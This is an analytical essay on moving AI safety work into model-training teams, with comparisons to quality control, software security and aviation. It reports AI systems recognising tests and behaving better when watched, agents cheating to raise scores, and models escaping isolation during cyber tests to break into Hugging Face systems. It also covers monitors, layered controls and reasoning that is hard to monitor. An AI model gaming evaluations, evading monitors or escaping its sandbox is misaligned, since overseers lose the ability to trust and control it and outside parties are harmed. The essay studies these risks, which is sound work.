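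Huising's study suggests that the safety group should keep some of the dull work too. A safety researcher who reads failed conversations every week and helps repair broken tests will hear about a change in the training data long before an annual auditor does. DiBenigno's study suggests assigning that researcher to one training team for years, while the safety group decides their pay and promotion and remains their daily company. A researcher who sits only with the training team hears about the launch date every day and may come to see signed exceptions as normal.

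AI safety researchers aren't a profession in the way that doctors are, because they have no licence and anyone can join. Abbott's definition of a profession doesn't require a licence, but without one, safety researchers have no legal claim to jurisdiction. A company can train and release a model without a safety researcher's signature unless its own rules or a law require one.

Many safety researchers also want to give their methods away, which doesn't fit well with a theory about occupations guarding their territory. Microsoft's security specialists published theirs in a book, and the central group grew afterwards. But sharing methods doesn't protect a group's budget. Both groups at Huising's university tried to avoid writing their knowledge down. Safety researchers will often publish theirs before anyone asks, so they need to decide before the handover what they will keep.

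The most serious objection is that researchers move freely between safety work and capability work, which aims to make models more able. Someone may belong to the safety group this year and the training team next year, so describing the two as occupations fighting over a task is misleading. This movement can help because researchers bring their expertise with them, much as Google's abuse team learned from reliability engineers how to run its own systems. But a safety researcher who hopes to join the training team next year has a reason not to annoy it, even while still in the safety group.

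Abbott's settlements describe AI companies better when applied to teams than to occupations, because the team holds the budget and the duty to check. It can lose both in a reorganisation even if every safety researcher keeps a job at the company.

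## What AI developers have moved into training teams, and what the precedents predict

AI safety researchers have already handed several of their methods over to training teams. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which owes much to a 2017 experiment by safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, is now routine work for the people who train language models. Even a company with no interest in safety would want it, because a model that follows instructions is easier to sell.

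Training on written principles developed similarly. In 2022 Anthropic described a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a short list of principles. The company now trains Claude on a much longer constitution.

Safety evaluations have become routine too. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI gave outside testers early versions of its o3 model as well as the versions it might launch. OpenAI also has its own alignment evaluations for post-training. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says these look for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the developer did not intend). A training team gains less from these tests than from human feedback, because passing them does not make a model more pleasant to use and a failure may delay its launch.

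### Whom the safety teams answer to

OpenAI's reorganisation in July 2026 changed who its safety teams report to. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the teams would report to Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over as interim head. Stan notes that OpenAI had now placed its safety organisation under a research leader twice in less than two years.

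The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness, its team for catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied this in August, but the newspaper did not withdraw its report. An OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times had also reported that senior staff in existing teams were taking over separate subjects. Nobody seems to have lost a job.

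The two accounts therefore match on most of the facts but differ on whether these leaders still make up a team. This difference matters when a risk spans more than one subject. Suppose a model falls just short of the danger limits for both cybersecurity and self-improvement. The leader for each subject could correctly report that the model passed. Someone else would have to assess what it could do with both abilities together, and under OpenAI's description that person is presumably Jain.

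At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, the dispute was about whether a safety team existed at all. In February 2026, after reports that xAI had dissolved its safety team, Musk replied that "everyone's job is safety". Feigenbaum had warned that everybody's job may become nobody's job. Nolan (2026) reports in *X-odus* that Jimmy Ba, a cofounder who had led both research and safety, left xAI the same month. His reasons are unclear, so his departure is poor evidence of a quarrel about safety, but it left xAI without the person who had been responsible for safety.

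Google DeepMind's safety researchers described a different arrangement in 2024. Safety specialists did some of the production work themselves, with one team doing safety training for the then-current Gemini models. Other teams studied the alignment of more advanced systems and tested models for dangerous capabilities. Under Anthropic's safety policy of the same year, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" made the final decision on whether safeguards were good enough for release. Both descriptions are two years old and may be out of date.

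### Outside assessors inside the companies

Developers have moved some safety work closer to training and have also begun to give outsiders inside access. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

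METR soon published a disagreement with its host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An assessor with no real independence would probably have left out the finding about the threshold.

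METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions. When the chair of a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, replied that the company could not share the missing material even with the committee. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", so the public has to trust METR's published judgement.

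OpenAI followed in November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. Transluce will study how well OpenAI's alignment evaluations work. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz compares Goodfire's arrangement to contract work in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

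The published terms differ in ways that affect what the public will learn:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | "Employee-like" | Limited to an agreed scope, for four months | A handful of models and selected evaluations, for six weeks |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic can redact non-public information | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Employees' remarks need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Results on models used only inside OpenAI stay private |
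| What the assessor can disclose about the limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether the findings depended on it | How redactions and refused confirmations affect the conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how that affected the conclusions |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI has not broken any commitment under the White House accord but has fallen short of Altman's promise. He still welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it.

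The ban on publishing results about internal models may be the most serious restriction on Transluce, because a developer usually runs its newest model internally before anyone outside can use it. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body with some power over the company will read them.

These arrangements are an unusual form of embedding because the specialists work for a different organisation. That should protect them from pressure over a training team's launch dates better than working in a separate team at the same company would. But the Army therapists who kept their independence and also got commanders to listen had worked with the same commanders for a long time. Six weeks is long enough to read transcripts but probably too short to become someone an engineer calls about a worrying result. The published terms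 also give the assessors the right to inspect and report, but not to stop a release.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). The accord has four layers: controls on models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). It is voluntary, and Basu (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026) sums up part of its message to the companies as "police yourselves".

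The White House announced the accord's first deadlines on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that by 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and an independent committee of each company's board will aim to meet by then to review compliance. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are meant partly to keep models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways".

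Musk's company xAI is now part of SpaceX, which has agreed to form a dedicated safety team. The agreement is a reversal for xAI, at least on paper.

A company could meet the deadlines in name only, by giving four existing employees a new title and signing a contract with an auditor on 30 December. The announced commitments don't set a date for the auditor to finish. They also don't say that the team or the auditor can delay a release, or that the team must be independent of the people who train the models. If a company could name a training run or launch that its new team changed, that would be better evidence of follow-through than a press release in January.

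### Routine techniques will stay with training teams

The precedents from software security and quality control suggest five predictions about AI safety work in training teams. The safest is that a technique that takes few resources to run and is easy to score will stay with the training team once it has moved there. Microsoft left threat modelling and code scanning with its product teams when it broke up the central group in 2014, and kept them there after the 2023 intrusion.

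Boeing returned inspections to its inspectors after the regulator objected. Inspections check whether work was done correctly, as a final safety evaluation does, whereas human-feedback training is a way of doing the work. This suggests that a final safety evaluation is more likely than human-feedback training to return to a separate group.

If several large developers took human-feedback training or training on principles away from their training teams because the teams were doing it badly, that would count against the prediction. None of the reorganisations at OpenAI or xAI did that. This is fairly weak support for the prediction, because the methods have been ordinary work for only a few years and help sell the product.

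### Central groups will keep four kinds of work

Software security groups kept the work of responding to incidents, researching new kinds of attack, setting standards and controlling exceptions. An AI company has the same reasons to keep such work in a central safety group, even after training teams take over routine tests.

OpenAI is a good test because its two critics and its defenders could all be right about the team's name but wrong about its work. The central functions have survived if Jain sets one standard for every subject and decides on every exception, but not if the leaders for biology and cybersecurity can each excuse a model from the rules for their own subject. The public statements from July and August are consistent with either arrangement.

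Research into new failures may be moving from the central group to outside organisations, which the prediction did not anticipate. OpenAI has asked METR to examine its largest reinforcement learning run to date for misbehaviour, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed, and METR will choose its own priorities within that run. Most companies in the software survey also hired outsiders to break into their products, but they kept staff who could understand what the outsiders found. An AI company that kept no such staff would be a clear counterexample, particularly if it continued to handle new failures well.

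### Release authority will fade unless it is written down

A safety group that can delay a launch only because senior people respect it will probably lose that power when those people leave or the schedule gets tight. The groups that kept their authority had a firmer basis for it. The medicines quality unit's authority comes from a federal regulation, and Google's reliability engineers have an error budget that executives agreed to in advance.

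OpenAI has a written rule of this type in its Preparedness Framework, which sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which meant it needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI applied the rule after both of the summer's changes. The rule therefore remained in use after the reorganisation of the people who had worked on it, which is evidence for the prediction.

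This evidence is incomplete, because a threshold determines when a model needs stronger safeguards, but somebody still has to judge whether they are strong enough. Microsoft's written rule on security exceptions also survived 2014, but the advisers who applied it had moved into a product division. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes an earlier stopping point, where developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. OpenAI calls the most rigorous form of this documentation an "aspirational north star", so the proposal is not yet a rule that would halt a run. Any such rule would also have to withstand the sprint from launch to launch that David Robinson criticised when he left OpenAI's safety team (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports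 quits*, 2026).

The prediction would be wrong if a safety group with no written authority kept holding back models for years, through changes of leadership. It would be too optimistic if groups with written authority lost the power to hold back models as often as groups without it.

### Measured failures will fall and unmeasured ones will not

Making training teams responsible for safety scores should reduce the failures those scores measure but make little difference to other failures. Kutasov and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained a model on cases similar to those in the test.

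Outside assessors could find failures that nobody else measures, if they write new tests and keep them from the training team. Suppose a developer's own tests show deception falling from 4% of cases to 1% over a year. If an outsider's unseen tests show 4% at both the start and the end, the prediction will have held. If the outsider's figure also falls to about 1%, the prediction will have failed, and training teams will have done better than the precedents suggest.

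Nobody has published such a comparison for these arrangements, but one incident shows how scores at launch can miss a serious failure earlier in development. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that during internal cybersecurity tests in 2026, the company's models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of its research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo stands to gain from that argument, since it wants to be one of the evaluators with earlier access, but its point about timing still seems right, because a company could have perfect scores at launch even if the same break-in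 had happened months before.

The first useful results may come from Transluce, which started work in early December and plans a fuller assessment in 2027. If it finds that OpenAI's evaluations already catch most deception and manipulation, then fewer failures go unmeasured than the older cases suggest.

### Central authority will return after a serious failure

Microsoft halted Windows development after the 2001 worms and appointed deputy security chiefs after the 2023 intrusion. Boeing brought back inspectors after the regulator found it had broken the rules. In each case, the company gave specialists more staff or influence within about a year.

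OpenAI has so far done the opposite. It reportedly broke up its Preparedness team weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, and even by OpenAI's account, separate subject leaders now handle the work. The company has since proposed documentation for training runs and let in outside assessors. These steps add scrutiny but don't give a central group more power over releases.

Not every precedent fits the prediction. After a Windows update deleted people's files in 2018, Microsoft did not bring back the testers it had laid off. The failures that did restore central authority were mostly larger, and an outside body was often pressing for change. The aviation regulator pressed Boeing, and a government review board pressed Microsoft in 2024. AI companies face less outside pressure. They have a voluntary accord and a parliamentary committee that cannot see the unredacted report.

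The summer of 2027, a year after the incident, is a fair time to judge the prediction for OpenAI. If no central group there can hold back a training run or a release by then, the prediction will have failed its first test. If one can, it will matter whether OpenAI gave it that power voluntarily or because a government required it.

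## Where the comparison with AI alignment fails

The argument for giving safety work to training teams has five premises: specialists know that the technique works and can teach it, the organisation can count failures soon enough to act, the product behaves the same whether or not anyone is inspecting it, someone can repair the failures that slip through, and the production team gains when failures fall. None of these held perfectly in factories or software companies, so a weak premise damages the argument only if it is much weaker for AI than it was in those industries.

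### Techniques that may not carry over

The main difficulty for factories and software companies was teaching people to use methods that already worked. Many of Eastman Chemical's trainees forgot how to use the control chart. Security specialists knew how to store passwords safely, but most of the developers in the password studies stored them badly.

It is less certain that alignment specialists have a technique that works. Lindsey (2026), who works at Anthropic on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey says that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In a factory, a fresh blade improves every pin the machine cuts, but a model that has learned to be honest with customers may still lie about whether its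 code passed a test.

The best evidence on the other side comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents try to reduce ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small models. Each agent worked on one failure. It searched the literature, proposed a method and training data, trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip, checked the scores and tried again.

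Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that AI agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between a model's starting score and a perfect one. The best methods worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while methods from six experienced researchers closed 20%. This comparison favors the agents, because one run included more than 150 attempts and the researchers could not revise their proposals after seeing results.

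In a more realistic trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. Since a program can already run methods like these, a training team clearly could too.

But Chen and colleagues chose failures that already had public tests. They also did not check whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is a large part of what a training team does. Their results are therefore compatible with Lindsey's complaint, because a method can reduce deception on several tests, including new ones, without making the model more trustworthy in general. The premise holds for failures already described and measured, roughly as it does in software security for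 known kinds of flaw.

### Counting failures and judging research

Two people with the same gauge will usually agree on whether a steel pin is too long. Counts of security flaws were less reliable, because the number of known flaws depends on how hard people look. Many alignment failures are probably no harder to count than security flaws. Chen and colleagues chose the failures they worked on partly because they could check fixes with a benchmark instead of relying on a person's fallible judgment.

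Safety research is much harder to score. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI models to choose the better of two safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experts' labels on 60% of 92 pairs. Random guessing would do that well about 4% of the time, so the model may have been only slightly better than chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

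Companies that hand the research itself to AI agents also have trouble checking the work. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three such projects at Arcadia Impact, a research organisation. Each run produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes, full of jargon, and researchers who read them often got the wrong impression. The agents sometimes cheated when told to raise a score, and it was hard to predict when they would. Anthropic found cheating attempts in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts from its own agents.

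AI agents' unintentional mistakes may be worse than deliberate cheating. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that agents could persuade researchers that a dangerous model is safe even if no agent tries to sabotage the work. When people cannot check a task well, they accept the agents' errors along with their correct work.

The argument for moving safety work into training teams holds only for techniques with a score. A training team can run these without judging research. To run the method for admitting ignorance, for example, it has to count made-up answers, which it can do every day. But somebody still has to decide which techniques should be scored, and a better dashboard for the training team won't help with that decision.

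### Models that recognise a test

Most manufactured products, such as a steel pin, can't detect when they are being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests, but engineers had to write that software on purpose. A language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehaviour unexpectedly fell to 0% in Anthropic's alignment tests. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, attributed the fall to the model realising when it was being tested. Anthropic had also trained the model on dilemmas like those in one of the tests, as Kutasov and colleagues describe, which may also have lowered the rate. Lindsey's team responded by altering the model's internal activity during the pre-release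 audit to make it less aware of tests.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of difficult situations but behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 1%. If the next version recognises 99% of them, the measured rate falls to 0.1%. The training team sees a tenfold improvement, although the model treats its users exactly as before. Running more of the same tests won't reveal the problem, because the rule of three holds only if the trials resemble real use.

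Reinforcement learning may teach models to aim for high scores, because it rewards whatever the grader scores highly. Working out what earns a high score could help a model on every coding exercise, unlike a trick that only passes one. A model that had learned to aim for high scores would have less reason to behave well when it expected no grading.

Security specialists could fairly reply that their opponents have always adapted. Attackers study each patch to see what it missed, and some malware behaves harmlessly when it detects that an analyst is running it. AI developers are borrowing the same kind of countermeasure, which is to make tests harder to recognize. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, for example, describes making the scenarios in its automated audit more realistic.

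The problem therefore has a precedent, but one that supports giving the work to specialists. Microsoft's product teams checked their own software, which did not tend to hide its flaws, while analysing programs that do hide things was a separate job.

Detecting when a model has recognised a test is also getting harder. Researchers can sometimes do it by reading the model's written reasoning, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. The alternative is to inspect the model's internal activity, which a training team is unlikely to learn to do from a yearly course.

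### What a developer can take back

A developer can withdraw a faulty model from its own service faster than a car maker can recall a car, so for many failures the premise about repair holds better for AI than for manufacturing. The exceptions resemble stolen passwords, which no software fix can retrieve. One example is the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

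Even finding out what needs repair can be expensive. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to review 50 petabytes of records for other unintended activity by its agents. By early October, OpenAI had notified the owners of six Australian government websites.

OpenAI has since tried to shorten the time before somebody steps in. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company says it aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying activity. For the most urgent alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and should pause the work if they can't. An hour would be an excellent response time for a bad Windows update, but it is a long time when an agent has already found a way onto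 the internet.

People usually justify accepting some failures by saying that developers learn from them. A company releases models gradually, finds problems while they are small, and improves its safeguards before the next model. OpenAI applies similar reasoning to policy, asking governments to agree on safeguards now and strengthen them with experience. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, objects that precautions suited to one model may stop working for the next. If abilities grow exponentially, a developer who waits for visible harm will respond too late.

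Both sides describe real failures. Gradual release is good for finding made-up answers, because users notice many of them and no product recall is needed. But it offers no protection during internal testing, and the models that broke into Hugging Face were being tested internally.

### Who gains when failures fall

A pin plant that makes fewer bad pins spends less on steel and rework. The company saves money even when the saving appears in the wrong division's accounts, as it did at the aerospace firm with the faulty circuit boards. Customers bear more of the loss from software security flaws, and much of the loss from AI safety failures can fall on people who have no dealings with the developer.

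Under Deming's k1/k2 rule, a company has less reason to check for failures when it bears only part of the damage. Suppose extra checks on a training run cost $1 million and a serious failure would do $100 million of damage. The checks are worth their cost if the chance of failure is above 1%. If the developer bears only a tenth of the damage, checking saves it money only when the chance is above 10%. At a 5% chance, the developer would save money by skipping checks that everyone else would want.

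The burden on the training team is more immediate. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. The company also says that its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

Before the July incident, OpenAI seems to have put its release schedule ahead of security warnings. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees warned top executives months earlier. The executives told them the tests had to move as quickly as possible for the models to come out on time. Competition adds to the pressure. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's argument that a developer who holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals.

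Safety work can also have commercial benefits. Training on human feedback made models both safer and easier to sell, and a model that answers "I don't know" is more useful to a lawyer than one that makes up a court case. AI companies have at least as strong an incentive to use methods like these as factories had to improve quality.

Developers also sometimes give up a launch or a training run. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer, the first time it had paused any development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In the autumn it shelved a launch of Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026). Both decisions followed either the break-in or tests that the company could not easily ignore. Such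 pressure is weaker than a standing incentive, but it is about as much as Microsoft had before the worms of 2001.

### Nuclear plants and airports

If several premises are weak, quality control and software security may be the wrong precedents. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years at the company. He proposed other precedents in an essay for The Atlantic, writing that AI developers should operate "like nuclear-power plants or busy airports", with layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one human error cannot lead to disaster.

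Robinson objected mainly to OpenAI's reliance on trial and error. He argued that releasing models, looking for problems and then improving safeguards guarantees periodic failures, and that these failures grow as models become more capable. He also wrote that he had never met a colleague there with experience of making aircraft fly safely or keeping a reactor from melting down. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do", he wrote, in a passage Constantin quotes. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company pauses training or holds models back when it needs to, and is strengthening its security and monitoring.

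The complaint about staff is the easiest to act on, because a company can hire a reactor safety engineer without solving any research problem. Layers of protection are harder to copy than they look, because the layers can share weaknesses. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes layers such as isolated environments during research, close monitoring during internal use, and safeguards that block misuse after release. If three layers each stop 90% of dangerous actions and fail independently, one dangerous action in 1,000 gets through all three. But if half of each layer's misses come from a weakness all three share, about 50 in 1,000 get through.

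Deming's inspectors became less reliable when they relied on each other. AI developers may have a worse version of this problem. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models, and a monitor and the model it watches could have learned the same blind spot from the same data.

Aviation is also a less reassuring example than Robinson's comparison suggests. Boeing had layers of inspection, a regulator and decades of experience, and an aircraft still left the factory missing four bolts. Aviation does have an outside body with the power to make Boeing restore its inspections. Robinson seems to agree that this matters, since he concluded that stronger outside incentives are a big part of the answer.

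### Safety cases for training runs

Nuclear operators use safety cases, which AI developers are now trying to adopt. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, proposed it for advanced AI, but thought more work was needed before safety cases could properly inform decisions.

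*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by Bu Shuqing, describes how OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines apply the idea to training runs. The case covers the model's alignment training, its isolation from other systems and the monitoring of its behaviour, including whether it recognises tests and adjusts to them. Someone other than the case's author then looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent report, which the training team must answer. The senior reviewers include a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

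These rules fix some of the weak premises. A safety case can rest on the argument that even a badly behaved model could not escape its isolated environment, instead of on a count of failures. The guidelines also hold the leader of a training run accountable for its safety case in performance reviews, which gives that leader a personal stake in it as well as in the launch date.

Their weakest point is probably the dissent report. After OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni from its safety staff, they wrote to its oversight bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Wang had helped lead the safety-case programme. OpenAI reportedly acted over alleged mishandling of sensitive information, and the three deny being the source of a leak. Whatever the merits of the dismissals, they say former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and a frightened employee will write a mild dissent report.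 The head of safety's veto has a similar problem, because after July's reorganisation using it could mean stopping a run that the head's own manager wants.

OpenAI doubts that it can make safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability. An engineer can argue that a pump will behave like the last hundred pumps of the same design, but each more capable model is a new design, and its new abilities are often the ones that matter for safety. This is a good reason to expect less certainty from a safety case for AI, but a team should still have one before it begins a run. If the team can't explain why the run is safe, it is useful to learn that before spending the money.

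### Which alignment tasks fit

The premises fail for different tasks, so "alignment" is too broad a category to accept or reject as a whole:

| Task | Weakest premise | Do the precedents fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model to follow instructions | None is seriously weak | Yes |
| Getting a model to admit ignorance | The technique may not carry over to new subjects | Yes, with hidden tests |
| Resisting known tricks that get round a model's limits | New tricks keep appearing | Yes, much as in software security |
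| Isolating and monitoring training runs | The training team pays in computing and delay | Yes, if someone outside the team can stop a run |
| Preventing deception by a model that recognises tests | The model may behave differently under inspection | Poorly |
| Supervising a model on work that people can't check | Nobody can reliably count the errors | No |
| Judging whether research shows that a model is safe | Reviewers can easily get the wrong impression | No |

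Chen and colleagues draw nearly the same line for automation, between failures that have a benchmark and problems such as supervising models on tasks too hard for people to check or getting a model to reveal what it knows. The overlap makes sense because a training team and an automated researcher both need a score that stays meaningful without someone with deeper expertise checking it.

The comparison holds for monitoring training runs only because the difficulty there is one of incentives. Companies have dealt with incentive problems before by giving someone else the power to stop the work. This would not help with a model that recognises its tests, because whoever held that power would see the same misleading score.

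Tasks can also move to a different place in the table as models improve. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), first written for colleagues at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger considers most current models fairly well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. People can count a model's deceptions today partly because they can still work out which of its statements are false. Once a model works mainly on problems its testers can't solve, the same training team could run the same test and get a score that covers only the easy questions.
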